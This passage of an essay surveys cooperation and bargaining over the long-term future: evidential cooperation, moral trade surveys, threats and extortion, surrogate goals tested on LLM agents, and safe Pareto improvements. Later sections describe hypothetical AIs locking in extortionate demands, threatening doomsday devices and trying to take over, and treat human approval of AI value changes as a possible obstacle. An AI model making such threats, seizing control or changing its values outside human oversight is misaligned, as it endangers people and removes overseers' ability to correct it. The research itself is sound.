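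Real agents also have many options, none of them labelled "cooperate", and may disagree about what counts as doing nothing. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats choosing a compromise as a bargaining problem in which nobody knows the others' values or circumstances. Nguyen suggests that agents could converge on the more abstract choice of committing to benefit the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. The FAQ also mentions an unpublished argument that agents' options differ so much that ECL is irrelevant.

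The most damaging objection to the case for compromise is that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni (2025) argues this in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. Jim Buhler made a similar argument in 2023, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, though he has since said that it may not reflect his current views. Buhler reasons that if two agents' decisions are linked, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture, which also shapes their values. So the agents whose decisions are linked to mine will mostly want what I want already. Any others will have values that are hard to predict, and someone who sacrifices her own goals for them may be a "sucker".

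Finnveden's 10% partly accounts for this, but it is a judgement about how similar minds are, and a much lower figure would leave little reason to change one's plans. Oesterheld is more optimistic and, according to the FAQ, guesses that acting on ECL is worth as much to his values as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in the resources of the correlated agents who share them. CLR published much of the early work on ECL but now says in its *Overview* of the subject that ECL is not one of its research priorities. Tomasik's rule of thumb does not depend on ECL, since repeated dealings and reputation are reason enough to give help that requires little sacrifice.

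### What cooperation asks for

Tomasik applies his rule to space colonisation, which many suffering reducers fear because it could spread suffering far beyond Earth. He suggests that they accept other people's ambition to settle space, provided the settlers work harder to reduce the suffering this would cause. Those who want colonisation would in turn shift effort from making it more likely to making it humane and well governed. Gloor similarly advises fixing a flawed paradise without destroying the happiness in it.

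People can easily choose the form of cooperation that suits them while believing they are being impartial, which Gloor calls "superrationalizing". For example, people with popular values might decide that everyone should support whatever benefits the most value systems, which would leave those with unusual values little reason to cooperate. Gloor sketches a procedure to counter this bias, without claiming that people should adopt it. Cooperators would start with the value systems they can observe on Earth, weighted by the number and influence of supporters interested in ECL, and look for what they are best placed to do for each. They might also spend an hour a month thinking about how to help a randomly chosen value system.

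Suffering reducers sacrifice the most when they cooperate to prevent human extinction. In 2013, in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, Tomasik argued that even pure negative utilitarians might want to prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He reasoned that most such disasters would leave survivors and could lead to wars and a reckless race to build AGI, with less room for compromise. In a note dated 20 July 2015, he withdrew his support for work against extinction risks other than AGI. Some catastrophes, such as a malicious use of biotechnology, now seemed to him to carry a substantial risk of killing everyone relative to the risk of merely causing chaos, and extinction would prevent humans from spreading suffering into space. He still supported work on AGI risk because most AGIs would colonise space and spread suffering even if humans were gone.

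This is consistent with his rule, which asks only for help that requires little sacrifice. A negative utilitarian who expects a colonised galaxy to contain immense suffering would sacrifice a great deal by helping humanity colonise it. But declining to help is very different from working against people who want humanity to survive.

Gloor is more willing to compromise on extinction risk. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, he estimates a chance of about 80–93% that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay space colonisation. He estimates that preventing all such catastrophes would make colonisation 10–20% more likely, and tentatively concludes that this is bad from a downside-focused point of view. Even so, he thinks that reducing extinction risk can be part of a fair compromise because so many people care about it, and that downside-focused altruists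 should not increase the risk. In return, he would like some effort to go into targeted work on s-risks to offset the expected harm.

### Do people accept moral trades?

Organisations already make some trades of this kind. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivian debt at a discount, and Bolivia created protected areas in the Amazon in exchange. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc counts this as a moral trade and notes that more than 140 debt-for-nature swaps have followed.

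Pelc tested whether individuals would trade with their opponents in two survey experiments on more than 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The first, with 2,244 respondents, resembled Ord's swap between the two sides of the gun debate. Respondents imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who was about to give the same amount to the opposing one. They could agree that both would instead give the money to a charity the respondent liked, such as a children's hospital. When the causes were Democratic and Republican, 86.2% accepted, compared with 73% when they were pro-choice and pro-life organisations.

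Pelc's second experiment was a harder test. It ran from 1 to 4 November, in the last days of the campaign, and all 2,139 respondents identified as Democrats or Republicans. The money would go to public parks, a cause less likely to stir strong feelings. About 83% still accepted, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderates. Acceptance hardly changed when Pelc described the other person as strongly committed instead of moderate.

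The swaps in both experiments were imaginary and no money changed hands, so respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Respondents who had just heard that the other side accepted felt slightly warmer towards that side, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One result suggests that people's willingness to trade depends on how they see the trade. In the first experiment, Pelc told some respondents about vote trading in Congress, expecting this to make the swap seem normal, but it made them less willing to accept. The effect was stronger among people who judge actions mainly by duties and principles, and disappeared among those who judge mainly by consequences. Pelc suggests that the comparison made the swap feel like a sale of sacred values, which people refuse to trade. He cites experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in which threats to such values led participants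 to reaffirm them more strongly. If he is right, openly presenting a compromise over the future as a trade could put off some of the people who would have to agree to it. But Pelc's respondents were swapping one donation for another, and he did not test how they would react to an offer of cash to give up a conviction.

Pelc also asked the first group for their main reason to hesitate. On party donations, 27% said they didn't trust Taylor to keep the deal, while 18% objected to trading on beliefs or felt they would be betraying their own. On reproductive rights, these moral objections were more common than distrust (29% to 23%). The distrust is reasonable, because in Pelc's model of the swap, someone who cares more about their party than about parks does best by secretly not redirecting their own donation while the other person redirects theirs. The Emacs and Vi clubs face the same temptation.

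## Would the bargain hold, and could threats make it worse?

Tomasik wants rival factions to reach a compromise before anyone launches self-replicating probes towards other stars, because distance would make later deals slow and hard to check. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, is 110 million light-years across. If every galaxy in it sent digital representatives to a congress at the centre, the farthest would take 55 million years to arrive, and news of the decisions would take as long to get back. Tomasik calculates that a trillion years would allow about 10,000 rounds of talks, though the expansion of space might reduce that number. A congress for the Milky Way alone could complete a round in about 100,000 years.

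A faction could send inspectors to a distant galaxy, but whoever ran that galaxy could destroy them, and the other parties might never find out. Tomasik thinks deals would hold better if each galaxy contained the same mix of factions, because they could keep one another in check. Before the first launch, the factions could divide space into territories or agree on a single compromise for every probe to carry. The second option would prevent any faction from cheating by settling more than its share. But a deal that lasts forever requires minds that keep the same goals for billions of years while they learn and change, and Tomasik thinks these would be very hard to build.

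An early deal also has to hold before anyone has good tools to enforce it. Markets work because courts uphold contracts, and Tomasik expects compromise to be much harder in the "wild west" of AI development, especially once one faction has no opposition left. Openness could help before then. In *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, Tomasik recalls the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that a country might give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince an enemy that the country is not preparing a surprise attack.

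In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about enforcement. They expect that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, allowing parties who distrust each other to trade. But if only a few people are left to bargain, they will represent fewer moral views, and could easily include no suffering reducers. Waiting may also worsen the terms, since very rich factions have fewer easily satisfied wants. Suffering reducers may therefore have to choose between good terms without enforcement and a binding deal that offers them little.

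### Why capable bargainers might still fail

Each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. In the 80/20 example, the Nash deal is W = 33.3 and E = 88.9. If the ecologists could convince the welfarists that their chance of winning was really 90%, the deal would move to W = 21.9 and E = 95.2. (These figures and the others below are new calculations from Tomasik's curve.) If the welfarists bluffed too, claiming a 35% chance and holding out for at least 35 points while the ecologists held out for 90, no deal would satisfy both, because W = 35 leaves the ecologists only 87.8.

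Even if both sides were perfectly honest about the odds, they could still disagree about what is fair. Suppose the welfarists favour the Nash deal, while the ecologists think both sides should gain the same number of points over fighting, which gives W = 30.6 and E = 90.6. If each side insists on what its own rule gives it, the welfarists demand 33.3 and the ecologists demand 90.6. No deal can meet both demands, so they fight. The welfarists end up 10.6 points worse off than if they had given way, and the ecologists 8.9, even though the two deals differ by less than three points for either side. CLR's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* cites work by Stastny and colleagues (2021) on how agents can come to make incompatible demands.

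Commitments can make such a clash irreversible. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for CLR, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has too. An AI could promise to back down if the demands conflicted, but its rival could exploit that promise by demanding more, so both may prefer to stay inflexible.

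Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, treats credibility as a central issue in strategic interaction. An agent is credible if others have reason to believe it will do what it says. Contracts, peace settlements and threats all depend on credibility. AIs that could inspect each other's code might find it easier to trust promises to cooperate, but also to believe aggressive commitments. The technology that would make Tomasik's bargain enforceable could therefore also make extortion more effective.

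### What a threat does to the deal

A faction can get a better deal by threatening to make its rival worse off if talks fail. Suppose the ecologists could commit to an action that, if talks failed, would lower the welfarists' expected score from 20 to 0 and leave the ecologists' at 80. The Nash deal would then maximise W × (E − 80), which moves it from W = 33.3, E = 88.9 to W = 25.8, E = 93.3. The ecologists gain 4.4 points and the welfarists lose 7.5, even though nobody carries out the threat.

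A threat can also push the welfarists' score below zero. Zero on Tomasik's scale is an outright victory for the ecologists, who would leave existing wild-animal suffering in place, but someone who deliberately created more suffering could make the outcome much worse. If the threat lowered the welfarists' no-deal score to −20, the Nash deal would give them 20, no more than they expected from the original race. At −100, it would give them only 8.8. They would accept because refusing would be so dangerous, but they would have been better off in a race without threats.

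An executed threat is worse still, because it creates suffering. Suppose the welfarists kept their original deal, worth 33.3 to them, but ran a 10% risk that talks would fail and someone would carry out a threat worth −100 to them. Their expected score would fall to 20, erasing their entire gain from bargaining.

People with suffering-focused views are especially vulnerable to extortion, though people with other values can face it too. A classical utilitarian can weigh the harm from an executed threat against happiness elsewhere, but a strong negative utilitarian gives that happiness no weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than the good things that would compensate for them. They also suspect that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if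 nobody carried out a threat.

One response to threats is never to give in. A threatener who knows that the target will refuse has nothing to gain. But in a discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that the threatener might commit first, wrongly believing that the target had some other policy. The target would then refuse as promised, and the threatener would carry out the threat.

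### Giving threats a harmless target

In unpublished work at CLR in 2016, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to limit this damage, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a blog post the following year. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that people give an AI agent so that others will threaten it instead of what those people really care about.

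Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain surrogate goals with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

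A surrogate goal therefore protects against executed threats but not against extortion. In the example where a threat moves the Nash deal to W = 25.8, an agent with a surrogate goal would accept the same poor deal. The threatener keeps her bargaining power, so she might accept the other agent's use of a surrogate goal.

A surrogate goal fails if Alice doubts that Bob's agent really cares about burnt money. Even if she believes it does, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat when both are equally hard for her to carry out. To give her one, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against his real interests, but this could backfire if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands after adopting the goal still dislikes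 the substitute threat, so it has a reason to keep those demands moderate. People who set the demands before the goal is adopted may ask for too much, because they know that a failed negotiation will not hurt them.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in agents built on older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They used 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly substitute. Telling the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. It worked much better to use three separate prompts, in which the model checked whether the scenario contained a substitute threat, translated that threat into the ordinary one, and responded to the translation. The model never saw the substitute when deciding, so it could not refuse just because the threat was harmless.

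Fine-tuning (further training on examples) matched the desired responses slightly better still but had larger side effects. The researchers also wrote 1,216 situations in which nobody had made a threat but an agent could stop money from burning. The three-step method changed the models' choices there by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. In the threat scenarios, the agents could only give in or refuse. A real target might take countermeasures or draw in a third party, and it is much less clear which response to a substitute threat would match those.

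### Improving every outcome at once

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), with the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and fear a war if both insist on annexing it. In their model, players leave the decision to representatives. Even if the players can't predict what the representatives will do, they can sometimes change the representatives' instructions to guarantee a better result for everyone.

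Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example based on the game of Chicken in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Each player can dare or swerve, and the outcome is worst if both dare. The first player's payoff is listed first.

| Choices | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
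| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the replacement game, the players write down their choices, reveal them together, and then take the actions they promised for that combination. They can do better than in the original game because the second player has an option the table omits, which is to concede everything, giving payoffs of 8 and 0. Nobody would expect a concession in the original game, because swerving is always better for the second player. But the players can agree in advance to use it and share the gains. For example, if the first player chooses to dare and the second chooses to swerve, the second concedes and the first gives them 3, so the payoffs are 5 and 3.

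Every payoff in the replacement game is half the original plus 2.5, so each player ranks the possible gambles as before. Someone who would have dared in the original game should therefore dare in the new one. Both players can accept the change even if each is sure that the other would have swerved, because they don't have to agree on who would have won.

Some games allow no such improvement. If the players have no option to concede, every outcome except the crash adds up to 6, so payments between them cannot improve one of these outcomes for one player without hurting the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. The players would promise never to crash and, whenever both dare, to pay the outsider the 24 points this saves. They would sell the outsider the right to those payments in advance. Factions dividing the whole reachable universe might have no outsider to sell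 to.

The players must also keep their promises. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied safe Pareto improvements that use promises others can check afterwards. Checking afterwards helps only while someone can still punish a broken promise.

Even when an improvement exists, each side must want to take part. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study bargaining between computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between two people. One time slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, nobody meets and both people get nothing. A program that can renegotiate makes the same opening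 demand as it would otherwise, but after a clash it will switch to the third slot if the other program agrees.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player will be willing to renegotiate far enough to guarantee that both get at least their own lowest payoff on the frontier. In the meeting example this minimum is 1. On Tomasik's curve it would be zero for each side, because the curve includes total victory for either. The welfarists would then avoid the negative outcomes that threats make possible, but they would not be guaranteed any share in the future.

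The proof assumes that the players submit their programs simultaneously, can read each other's code exactly, know each other's payoffs, and believe that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni now wants to know which of these assumptions are necessary. He also acknowledges that the existing algorithm should be reworked, because it offers the fallback even to a rival that bargains more aggressively, which invites exploitation. More generally, a party that expects failure to be mild may raise its demands, much as insured people may take more risks. Others might then refuse to take part unless they could verify that it had not raised its demands. And if the parties favour different safe Pareto improvements, they must also bargain over which one to use.

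A safe Pareto improvement may also leave the conflict in place. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while its rival demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Renegotiation leaves both demands unchanged, and when those demands clash, the AIs still try to take over, but without the doomsday device.

DiGiovanni expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default, but worries that people or early AIs could rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a surrogate goal, the AI could not adopt one. CLR plans to look for similar mistakes in current models, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test for them.

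### What threats mean for choices after AGI

A few executed threats could spoil an otherwise excellent future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly-great" if it achieves most of the value it could. On any view that weighs bad things heavily against good ones, they think trade is unlikely to lead to such a future if executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources. As in Gloor's flawed paradise, a bad 1% can outweigh a good 99% if bad things count 100 times as much as good ones.

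Their answer for other views depends on whether there is a limit to how good the future can be. If there is, a mostly great future is likely for a view that adds good and bad together without giving extra weight to the bad. If the view counts good and bad separately, more good things cannot make up for the harm once the good reaches its limit, and the future's overall value may be zero or negative. If there is no limit, the outlook is uncertain even without extra weight on the bad, because such views may gain little from trade.

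Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up a lot. But they doubt that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would be stable. In the 80/20 example, the ecologists gain 4.4 points from their threat, so they would lose by agreeing to a ban unless they feared threats from someone else.

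That is a reason to agree on rules about threats early, while nobody knows who will be in a position to make them. One possible rule is to calculate the disagreement point as if no one had made a threat. The ecologists and welfarists would then bargain from 80 and 20, whatever either side had threatened. They could adopt this rule before settling how to divide the future, though someone would still have to enforce it.

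Concentrating power could also reduce the danger, because a ruler without rivals has nobody to threaten or fear. But suffering reducers would then depend entirely on that ruler's values. If several factions keep some power, suffering reducers have partners to bargain with, but any partner could also threaten them.
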